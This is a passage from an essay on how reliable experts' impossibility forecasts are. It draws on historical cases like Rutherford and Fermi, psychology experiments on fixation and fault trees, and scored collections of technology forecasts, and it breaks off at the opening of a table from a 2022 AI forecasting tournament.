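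A working reactor was less certain, because it required physical properties within a fairly narrow range. Large quantities of uranium lie in the ground without exploding, so the conditions for a chain reaction had to be absent from ordinary ore yet easy enough for engineers to create.

### How writers on AI risk use these stories

The philosopher Toby Ord tells both stories in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. He adds that eminent scientists dismissed flight and that Wilbur Wright reportedly thought it was fifty years away. Ord concludes that a confident dismissal by eminent scientists is a reason to doubt that a technology is coming, but not to bet our lives against it.

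In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky uses the cases to argue that no clear signal will convince everyone that artificial general intelligence is close. Most people learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, and nuclear energy probably still seemed fifty years away to outsiders while the first reactor was running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard in *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn against assuming that human ingenuity will fall short.

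Michael Aird (2020), replying to Ord and Yudkowsky in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agrees with their conclusions but thinks the cases support them less clearly than the two suggest. Ord writes that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning" after Rutherford's speech, but acknowledges in a footnote that historians disagree about the timing and about how much Szilard had worked out. Szilard recorded his recollection decades later and gave no exact date.

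Aird also points out that Rutherford's remark helped provoke its own refutation, which he thinks makes the error less surprising. A commenter replied that this makes matters worse, because if confident dismissals spur people to prove them wrong, experts could be least reliable about the technologies they dismiss most firmly. Aird conceded part of this, though he expects the effect to be small in most fields. It was probably small here too. Rutherford's speech did not lead Hahn and Strassmann to discover fission, and the Paris group looked for neutrons without Szilard's prompting. Rutherford's forecast would probably have failed at about the same time even if Szilard had never read the newspaper.

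Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect to delay a terrible new weapon for as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* supports part of this, reporting that he feared the energy of the nucleus might be released before people had learned to live in peace. This fear does not show that he lied about the physics, and his pessimism about proton beams can be explained without a hidden motive. Ord says that even if Jenkin is right, the public could not have trusted the leading authority. Aird accepts this only for subjects where experts have a motive to hide their views.

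Fermi's estimate of ten per cent may not have been a forecasting failure. If he was good at judging probabilities, one in ten of the things he rated at ten per cent should have happened, and this may have been one of them. The outcome was five times as likely on a forecast of fifty per cent as on Fermi's, but that is only one result. To judge Fermi, we would need many of his forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

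Some commenters objected that most people who hear "remote possibility" from an expert would assume a chance much smaller than one in ten, so the public is misled whether the expert misjudges the odds or describes them badly. Aird agreed that both are problems but noted that they have different remedies. Asking for a number, as Rabi did, clears up a misleading phrase but doesn't correct a bad estimate.

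Aird is also cautious about drawing lessons from the surprise of Hiroshima, because the bomb was a wartime secret. Even Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. When Aird wrote, AI companies published much more about their work than the bomb project had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting, replied that AI research might become secretive by the time the most important advances arrive.

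### Four cases out of how many?

Aird's most important objection is about selection effects. Ord and Yudkowsky presumably looked for failed forecasts, or remembered those that suited their argument, so their cases may not be representative.

Suppose experts have made 1,000 impossibility forecasts. If they were right 99% of the time, ten forecasts failed, and if they were right only 1% of the time, 990 failed. An author looking for four striking failures could find them in either case, so the four examples are almost no evidence about which figure is correct. If someone instead drew four forecasts at random and all four had failed, that would strongly favor the lower figure. The chance of that result is about one in a hundred million if experts are right 99% of the time, and 96% if they are right 1% of the time.

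A commenter defended small samples by pointing out that if you have no idea what sweets weigh, weighing one from a packet tells you a great deal. That is true if the sweet is picked at random, but not if someone has searched the packet for the heaviest one.

Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all drew on the same few cases. He took this as weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find, though he thought it more likely that the three writers had influenced one another. Another commenter objected, fairly, that one can find an excuse for almost any failed forecast, such as secrecy or an unclear quotation. Anyone who excuses Rutherford because of doubts about his wording should be just as strict before crediting an expert with a correct forecast.

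Kokotajlo made the best case for using the examples anyway, arguing that when the full list of important technologies is short, even hand-picked cases can set a minimum for the share that came as a surprise. If there have been only a hundred really important technologies, and two of them, aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% did. If there have been only twenty, the figure is at least 10%.

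The argument depends on a list of important technologies compiled without regard to whether they were surprises, and it assumes that the next technology will resemble those on the list. It also measures how often the world is surprised, not how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Aird accepted this point but noted that Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes seem to be discussing technology forecasts in general. Still, a minimum of 2% to 10% may be enough for deciding whether to take precautions, for the reason Rabi gave Fermi.

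The same problem affects *Overconfident Pessimism*, an earlier essay that used the Rutherford and Wright quotations. It criticizes scientists who say that the future is very hard to predict and then confidently put a technology more than fifty years away. That criticism is sound, since anyone who knows so little about the future can't rule out the technology arriving within fifty years. The essay originally also accused the scientists of overconfidence, but its author withdrew the accusation after a reader asked how anyone could know that without counting the pessimistic forecasts that came true.

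### When the pessimists had good reasons

Soon after criticising Fermi, Yudkowsky partly changed his mind. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), he reports an argument that every practical route to nuclear weapons depended on uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. The common form, uranium-238, cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Engineers can turn it into plutonium, which can sustain one, but this takes a great many neutrons, and in practice those come from a reactor that runs on uranium-235.

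Yudkowsky had assumed that with so many elements available, at least one would probably work. As a commenter explained, this treats the elements as independent chances, whereas fission generally releases neutrons and every route to a reactor depended on uranium-235, the only natural material that could start one.

The supply of that material was partly luck, because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238. Two billion years ago, uranium-235 made up more than 3% of natural uranium, and chain reactions started naturally in deposits at Oklo in Gabon. Two billion years from now it will make up about 0.14%, and a reactor like Fermi's, built from natural uranium, will not work. This shows that a low estimate was easier to defend than Yudkowsky had thought, although it doesn't show that Fermi had uranium-235 in mind when he said ten per cent.

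Yudkowsky then asked for other cases in which scientists were wrongly pessimistic but had the better argument on the evidence of their day. His own example was Lord Kelvin, whose estimate of the Sun's age was far too low because nobody knew about nuclear energy. Readers suggested several more:

- **The Earth's motion.** If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year. Early astronomers saw no shift and reasonably concluded that the Earth stood still, but the stars were much farther away than they supposed.
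- **Continental drift.** Geologists rejected it when its supporters had no workable account of what moved the continents.
- **Crystals one atom thick.** Theory indicated that such a sheet would be unstable. In 2004 physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The theory applied to very large, unsupported sheets, and one reader thought it had been careless to forget that a sheet could rest on something.

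Graphene is the only case that involves making something, and the experts in that case overlooked a simple support. The case of the physicists who doubted Marconi is a better answer to Yudkowsky's question, because they had almost no evidence of the atmospheric layer that proved them wrong.

### Quotations that nobody can trace

Some of the best-known failed forecasts may never have been made. Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, supposedly said in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented. Nobody has found a source, and his official report for that year described a growing number of patents. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that the world needed about five computers. There is no record of this either, and IBM traces the story to his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that the company had expected five orders for a new machine and received eighteen.

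Yudkowsky adds a doubtful example of his own. He writes that shortly before building the first reactor, Fermi said nuclear energy was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, but Yudkowsky gives no source. Aird checked the first and last entries in a list of dismissals of flight that Yudkowsky had linked to. He found support for the first, but found the last only on pages that repeated it without a source.

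People repeat such quotations because the speaker turned out to be badly wrong, and an invented quotation can be more wrong than anything a real expert said. Lists of these quotations therefore make experts look worse than they were, and leaving out the correct forecasts adds to this effect.

### Pessimists who were right

In the same 1901 article in which he argued against flight, Newcomb correctly dismissed the idea of making rain with explosives, which the US government had paid to test in Texas ten years earlier. Water vapour condenses when moist air cools, but an explosion heats the air and shakes it briefly. Condensing enough vapour for a centimetre of rain over one square kilometre also releases as much heat as about 6,000 tons of TNT. A small trigger can release a large store of energy, as a neutron does in uranium, so the amount of energy doesn't rule out the idea by itself. But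 nobody could explain how an explosion would trigger rain, and the Texas trials had produced no convincing results.

Cold fusion is a more recent case. In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had fused nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in a palladium electrode at room temperature. Their evidence was unexplained heat. Physicists replied that when deuterium nuclei fuse in known ways, about half of the reactions release a neutron. One watt of heat would require about 1.7 trillion reactions a second and so produce more than 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to kill someone working next to the apparatus within hours, yet the chemists were in good health. The claim therefore required both an unknown way for the nuclei to overcome their repulsion and an unknown reaction that released almost no neutrons. Many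 laboratories tried the experiment within weeks, but the effect never became reproducible.

The nuclear-powered aircraft lasted longer. The United States spent about a billion dollars on it between 1946 and 1961, hoping for a bomber that could stay in the air for days. Engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground, and a converted bomber carried a small reactor on test flights, but no reactor ever powered an aeroplane. Sceptics had pointed to the weight of the shielding. Halving the gamma rays that matter most takes about 15 grams of material per square centimetre, whether the material is lead, iron or water. Cutting the radiation to a millionth takes twenty halvings, or about 3 tonnes per square metre, so a shield with an area of 20 square metres would weigh about 60 tonnes. Designers could save weight by putting part of the shield around the crew, but then the aircraft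 would be dangerous to anyone near it on the ground.

| What the pessimists rejected | Did that method succeed? | What happened to the wider goal |
|---|---|---|
| Power from proton beams | No | The neutron chain reaction released atomic energy |
| Rain from explosives | No | Since 1946, seeding suitable clouds has produced modest amounts of extra snow or rain |
| Fusion in a palladium electrode | No | Researchers still pursue fusion power by other methods |
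| Bombers powered by reactors | No | Refuelling in the air and long-range missiles met the military need |

Rutherford belongs in this table if he meant only what the Times passage says. In all four cases the experts were right about a particular method, but would have been wrong to extend the conclusion to the whole goal, as Eve's version of Rutherford's statement does. An engineering substitute even helped the pessimists' forecast about the bomber hold, because missiles removed the reason to keep working on the aircraft.

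An observer could partly have told these cases from the famous failures in advance. The shielding argument was strong because it hardly depended on the material, so a new alloy would not have helped, whereas Newcomb's law about flying machines applied only to enlarged copies of one design. The critics of cold fusion had a prediction that anyone with a neutron detector could check. In both the shielding and cold fusion cases, the critics had worked out what would have to change for them to be wrong. But these cases are as hand-picked as the failures, and other pessimists may have met the same standard and still been wrong.

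The number of proposals that fail also matters. One reader told Yudkowsky to look through old journals and note how many amazing breakthroughs came to nothing. Since most proposed breakthroughs fail, an expert who doubts each new one will usually be right, even without a good argument. Such a record would be weak evidence that the expert can judge whether a goal is achievable at all, because only one of the proposals has to work.

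## What experiments show about experts and missed alternatives

Historical records rarely show why an expert missed a substitute. Newcomb may never have thought of twisting a wing with cables, or he may have thought of it and judged it hopeless. Psychologists can separate such explanations more easily in experiments, because they know the answers to the puzzles they set and can change one thing at a time. They have found that knowing a familiar method can keep people from seeing a better one, even when they are looking for it, and that people underestimate how likely the possibilities missing from a list are. It is less clear how far these findings apply to a scientist forecasting the next fifty years.

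### Candles and water jars

In the 1930s the German psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to mount small candles on a door, using anything on a table that held tacks and a few small cardboard boxes, among other things. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them. All seven people who found the boxes empty solved the problem. When the boxes contained the candles, tacks and matches, only three out of seven did. Duncker called this functional fixedness, meaning that people who see an object doing one job find it hard to imagine it doing another.

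Fourteen people is a tiny sample, but Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952 with 57 students and got a similar result. Of the students given empty boxes, 86% succeeded, compared with 41% of those given full boxes.

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a method can have the same effect as an object. He asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars. For example, with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After five problems of this type, he gave them two that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the long method works, but so does 23 − 3. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that more than 80% of participants kept using the long method.

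Luchins then set a problem that the long method could not solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. Of the people who had practised the long method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group who had not. Many of those who failed said that the problem had no solution. This was a small-scale forecast of impossibility, because they had correctly found that their method did not work and concluded that no method would. However, they were not experts, since they had learned the method only a few minutes earlier.

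### Chess players who had already found a good move

In a study published in 2008, Bilalić and colleagues tested experts in their own field. They showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position allowed a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar checkmate in three. The smothered mate is a famous manoeuvre in which a player sacrifices the queen to make an enemy piece block its own king's escape. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible. All of them now found the three-move win, so they had the knowledge they needed, although they had also had more time to study the board.

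The researchers gave weaker players only the second position to measure the effect. The table gives strength as the number of standard deviations above the average rated player.

| Players shown both wins | Found the shorter win | Weaker players shown only the shorter win | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (5) | 50% | Class A (2) | 63% |
| Masters (4) | 18% | Class B (1) | 13% |
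| Candidate Masters (3) | 0% | Class C (0) | 0% |

The Grand Masters, who are stronger still, all found the shorter win. The other experts did about as well as players three standard deviations below them, who would normally have no chance of beating them. The last row is weak evidence for this, because two scores of zero could hide a large difference. But a second experiment with four other problems showed a similar gap, with no scores of zero. International and Grand Masters found 92% of the best moves, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. The three weaker groups scored 91%, 66% and 47% when the familiar move was unavailable.

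All the players in the first experiment noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something better, typically for seven to ten seconds. Those who failed to find it had not given up sooner than those who succeeded. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) uses recordings of players' eye movements to show that the first idea draws attention to the parts of the board that fit it, even when players believe they are looking for alternatives. An expert who honestly reports having looked for alternatives may therefore have spent that time still examining the first idea.

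The researchers also showed both solutions to twelve other experts and asked what share of players would find the shorter win. The experts guessed 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 18% and zero. One expert said that no Master would miss it. We are in the same position when we read Barlow on the telegraph, because adding cells to the battery looks obvious once we know it worked.

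Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, independently confirmed the eye-movement result. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, they tested 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the better move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, found a similar effect with words. People were worse at solving an anagram when three of its letters spelled a familiar word.

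The result with blunders makes the chess studies a less exact match for impossibility forecasts. The players stopped at a familiar method that worked, whereas Bickerton and Barlow had shown that the familiar method failed. When a familiar method fails, chess experts seem to move on to something else.

A third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues comes closer. They showed three positions to twelve specialists in a particular line of play. In the first, a well-known plan worked. In the second, one piece stood on a different square and the plan failed. All twelve players judged both positions correctly. In the third, that piece stayed on its new square, but several other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five Grand Masters saw this, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players mentioned the plan in this position and then rejected it. They had applied a sound objection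 from one position to another where it no longer held, much as the National Academy's committee applied the weight of industrial gas turbines to aircraft.

### Does expertise protect against fixation?

In chess, stronger players are more likely to find the better alternative. In the first experiment, a drop of 100 rating points divided a player's odds of finding the shorter win by 3.67, and about 300 points separate an average International Master from an average Candidate Master. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment in which experts looked at the relevant pieces more often than intermediate players did, and the difference appeared within the first five glances.

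Other studies found that knowledge could hurt performance. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word-association test when their knowledge suggested the wrong answers. Expert bridge players still beat novices after researchers altered the rules, but deep changes disrupted the experts more than the novices. Bilalić and colleagues object that these people were working outside their expertise, since knowing about baseball, for instance, doesn't make someone an expert in word association.

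That is a fair defence of expertise, but it applies less to forecasters, because engineering substitutes often come from outside the expert's field. Every strong player in the chess study already knew the kind of checkmate they missed, whereas no astronomer of Comte's day could have taught him how to work out a star's chemical composition from its light.

Every one of these puzzles also had a hidden solution, so anyone who said there wasn't one was bound to be wrong. Like Clarke, the experimenters had selected cases in which pessimism fails. To test judgements of impossibility, they would need to mix positions that contain a better move with positions that don't, and ask players how likely each position is to contain one. A player who had learned to suspect a better move everywhere would do well in the published experiments but badly in this test.

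People also solved the puzzles alone, in minutes. A scientific field has many people working over decades, and only one of them has to see the alternative. Henry, for example, was not bound by Barlow's choice of battery. Fixation can therefore explain why a particular expert makes a bad forecast without implying that the whole field will stay stuck.

### Causes left off a list

Forecasters also have to judge how much they have failed to think of. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this by giving college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible causes of a failure into branches. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged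 to each branch.

Other students saw a shorter tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Those causes had not gone away, so they now belonged under "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the figures needed to check whether the students allowed for this:

- With the full tree, students put 7.8 failures out of 100 under "all other problems" and 39 under the three branches that the shorter tree omitted.
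- With the shorter tree, "all other problems" should therefore have risen to 46.8.
- It only doubled, to roughly 15.

The students assigned about 30 too few failures to the category. Only about a fifth of the 39 failures that should have moved into it did, and the students divided the rest among the three causes still listed.

Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, however, found that people who knew more about the subject came closer to the right adjustment, though they still fell short.

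Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the likelihood of causes left out of a fault tree. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, since a corroded cable might count as a battery problem. Or they may give too little weight to causes that don't come to mind. Russo and Kolzow concluded that this third problem was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that uncertainty about categories could add to it. The first explanation doesn't apply to forecasters who draw up their own list of routes.

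The catch-all, the probability a forecaster reserves for unlisted routes, is like the students' "all other problems" category. But the students' answers had to add up to 100, so neglecting one cause inflated the others, while a forecaster who has refuted every known route has only the catch-all left. In a follow-up experiment closer to the forecaster's case, leaving causes out of the tree lowered people's estimate of the total probability that a car would fail to start.

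Suppose the unlisted routes to some goal should be given a 30% chance of success, and a forecaster gives them only a third of that, as the students did. After ruling out all the known routes, the forecaster then puts the chance of reaching the goal at 10%. There is no reason to expect the same fraction for new technology, but forecasters there plausibly err in the same direction. Their error may even be larger, because the mechanics could at least have recalled the missing branches.

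The experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but it did not test which group was closer to the truth because it did not compare their answers with records of real breakdowns. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that did have a true answer, in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed. Because the engineers all judged the same embankment, this is weaker evidence than seven independent misses, but their ranges were clearly too narrow for that problem.

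### Longer lists can mislead too

It might seem that forecasters should simply write longer lists. In the original fault-tree study, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, although it covered exactly the same causes. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around this kind of result in 1994. They proposed that people judge a description by the support s that they can find for it, and that the probability they give to A rather than B is

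s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support depends on the wording. If A consists of two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

so naming the cases, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise the total.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students what share of American deaths had various causes. Students who judged natural causes as a single category put them at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. For unnatural causes, judging accidents, homicides and the rest separately raised the estimate from 32% to 53%, even further above the true figure of about 8%.

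Enthusiasts for a technology can overestimate its chances by listing many routes to it. Someone who gives every route at least a 1% chance will calculate at least a 63% chance of success from 100 independent routes, even if all of them are hopeless (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Pessimists underestimate the chances when they refute the listed routes and forget the unlisted ones. Forecasters can check for both errors by making a second estimate from how often similar goals have been reached, and looking for the reason if the two estimates differ.

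### Problems sent to strangers

If experts get stuck on familiar methods, people from other fields might do better. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, examined this using 166 research problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could compete for a cash prize. The firms' own scientists had already tried to solve most of them, in some cases for years. Outsiders solved 49, or 29.5%.

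The researchers then surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each extra point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Women also won more often than men, though only seven of the winners in the survey were women. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this difference to fresh perspectives women gained from being kept at the margins of science.

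The effect of distance is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. Winners also spent about 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others, so effort mattered too. The sample contains only outsiders who thought they had something to offer, so it does not show that a randomly chosen biologist would beat a chemist at chemistry.

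In the same survey, nearly three-quarters of the winners (72.5%) said they had adapted, wholly or partly, a solution that they or someone else had already developed. So for many of these problems, a way around the obstacle already existed, but the firm's scientists had not come across it. An expert who has searched his own field thoroughly has less reason to be confident that he has ruled out solutions of this kind.

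Still, 117 of the 166 problems went unsolved, even with thousands of scientists looking at them. The typical deadline was a few months, so some of these may have been solvable with more time. The firms also chose which problems to post and presumably left out any they thought hopeless. The 29.5% solve rate therefore does not measure how often impossibility forecasts fail, particularly since the firms may never have called the problems impossible.

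### Reputation as a rival explanation

All these experiments concern what people think, but a public forecast also depends on what they are willing to say. Suppose a scientist must say yes or no to a new technology, and that endorsing a failure would embarrass her nine times as much as dismissing a success. If she thinks the technology will succeed with probability p, then to minimize her expected embarrassment she should say yes only if p exceeds 9(1 − p), which means p must be above 90%. She could therefore think success was more likely than not and still dismiss the technology in public, without having overlooked anything.

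Scientists may well suffer more for wrongly endorsing an idea than for wrongly rejecting one. Colleagues remember who endorsed cold fusion, while a scientist who rejects a wild idea usually has plenty of company and may die before anyone proves him wrong. Fermi's "remote possibility" may be an example, if Szilard was right that Fermi wanted to seem conservative. There is also good evidence from economics that incentives shape forecasts. In 1999 David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found that the forecasters who strayed furthest from the consensus tended to work for the firms that gained most from publicity.

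That finding also shows that incentives can favor optimism. A company raising money or an inventor seeking a contract gains from an optimistic forecast, so concern for reputation is likely to lead to pessimism mainly among people who have a standing to protect and nothing to sell. Newcomb fits that description, but Preece fits it less well because he was defending his own law.

Incentives can't explain the laboratory results, since the chess players wanted to find the shorter win and the mechanics had nothing to gain by forgetting the ignition system. A stronger motive may make fixation worse. In 1962 Sam Glucksberg offered people money for solving the candle problem quickly. They were faster than unpaid participants when the tack box was empty, but about three and a half minutes slower when it was full.

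Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the same experts for a public statement and an anonymous probability. If reputation is the main cause of the experts' pessimism, the anonymous probabilities should be clearly higher. If the experts have overlooked the alternatives, both answers should be equally pessimistic, and paying them for accuracy might not help much.

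## Collections of forecasts scored against what happened

Laboratory puzzles can show how someone overlooks an alternative, but to measure how often real forecasters get technology wrong, researchers have to collect old forecasts without regard to how they turned out and compare each one with what happened. A few have done this for technology in general, and since 2022 large groups of forecasters have made numerical forecasts on specific questions about AI. None of these collections counts impossibility forecasts separately, so they can't be used to work out how often such forecasts fail, but they do show which kinds of forecast tend to go wrong and in which direction.

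### Technology forecasts from 1890 to 2020

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. He also found that expertise in the specific field made no difference, and that general technical expertise had a weak effect at best. Experts may still have known more than laymen, because the two groups could have scored the same if the experts took on harder questions.

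In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that threshold, as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

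The rule was strict enough that one judge could make a forecast fail. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2, meaning that a good prediction had come true, and the eighth gave it a 3, meaning "not yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Vaguely worded forecasts were therefore more likely to fail, because judges were more likely to disagree about them.

The judges gave their highest ratings to the forecasts about cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and uses for lasers, and their lowest to those about human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

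Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, but Muehlhauser estimated their confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. They called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83%, so they must have put the main list above that. They should then have expected at least 83 successes, but got about 45. Clarke's first law holds that a distinguished scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and this list gives it little support. However, Clarke set no deadline, and some of the failed forecasts, such as human hibernation, may still come true.

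Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasters also overestimated the waiting time as often as they underestimated it, which counts against a general bias towards pessimism about dates.

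*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most favourable result. Expert assessors gave forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76. Forecasts about handling information were much more accurate than forecasts about physical effects. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts named lines of research that had materialised or remained promising, but this is an easy standard to meet, since a project can remain promising for decades without producing anything. Armed forces also pay for the research their planners recommend, which may have helped some of these forecasts come true.

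### Why these studies teach less than one might hope

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the existing studies and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that little could be learned from them. He also commissioned a new study from the group behind Fye's paper and found it hard to learn from as well.

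Vague wording is one reason forecasts are hard to score. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can score that without deciding what counts as reliable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to score, because anyone can compare it with the measured figure of about 370. But even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

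A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecaster can build a good record with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. In his studies of political forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave every question a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so that he could compare experts with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The technology studies rarely allow such a comparison, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random baseline that Fye and colleagues used.

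Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, and few had reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. These problems are worse in forecasts of impossibility. Barlow, for example, called the telegraph "impracticable" without giving a date or a probability.

### The missing denominator

Calculating how often impossibility forecasts fail requires knowing how many experts made and how many were later refuted. The famous cases are all refuted forecasts, and nobody has counted the total. Kahn and Wiener's list consists of things that were expected to happen, and the military forecasts also describe technology that was expected to appear. Wise's predictions of no change come closest to impossibility forecasts, but expecting ships to keep burning coal is different from claiming that no other fuel could work.

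A researcher could build the missing collection by going through every issue of several engineering journals over a few decades and recording each claim that something could not be done. Each entry would need the exact target, any deadline and the methods the expert had considered. The collection would also have to include forgotten engineers who correctly rejected bad ideas.

Open-ended claims would still be hard to score, because a claim that something will never happen can be refuted but not confirmed. If 1% of the remaining claims were refuted each year, 18% would have failed after twenty years and 63% after a hundred. Two researchers who scored the same list at different times could therefore reach opposite conclusions about experts. To avoid this, they would have to report a failure rate per decade, calculated separately for claims that rest on a law of nature and claims that rest on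 the limits of a known method.

### Why a trend can outlast the methods behind it

Albright says the computing forecasts did well because capabilities were already rising and costs already falling in 1967, and both trends continued. Kahn and Wiener did not need to know how engineers would keep the trends going.

A graph of performance records the best result by any method. When one method reaches its ceiling and engineers replace it, the graph continues past that ceiling, whereas an analysis of the old method stops there. Extrapolating the graph therefore uses past experience to allow for substitutes that nobody has thought of yet, provided they keep arriving at about the same rate.

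Lithography shows how well extrapolation can work. The half-pitch of chip features fell from about 1,250 nanometres around 1980 to 43 around 2010, halving roughly every six years. At that rate, it would have been 14 nanometres in 2020. Factories reached about 12, even though they had switched to extreme ultraviolet light in between. This comparison makes extrapolation look a little more reliable than it is, because chipmakers planned around the trend and paid for whatever would sustain it.

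The US National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), cautions that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change. For example, an engineer who understood the heat problem could have forecast processor clock speeds better than one who only extended the trend line. Trends that depend on growing budgets are also fragile. Spending that has to triple every year goes from $100 million to $100 billion in just over six years, and few organisations could afford to triple it again.

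Extrapolation is also useless before there is a trend. In 1933 the world's output of nuclear power was zero, as it had always been, and a line through those points stays at zero. The same difficulty affects substitution analysis, a technique that the council describes for predicting when a new product will displace an old one. In the version named after John Fisher and Robert Pry, the new product's market share f follows

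f/(1 − f) = e^(b(t − t₀)),

where t is the year, b sets the speed of the change and t₀ is the year in which the share reaches half. If a product goes from 1% to 10% of the market in five years, the ratio on the left rises elevenfold. Another five years at the same rate brings the share to 55%, and five more to 93%. The method can thus give early warning that a small newcomer will take over, but only after the newcomer is on sale. It could not have told Comte about the spectroscope.

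### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts about AI avoid some of Muehlhauser's problems, because organisers now write precise questions and ask for probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute has since scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers.

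Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI systems achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
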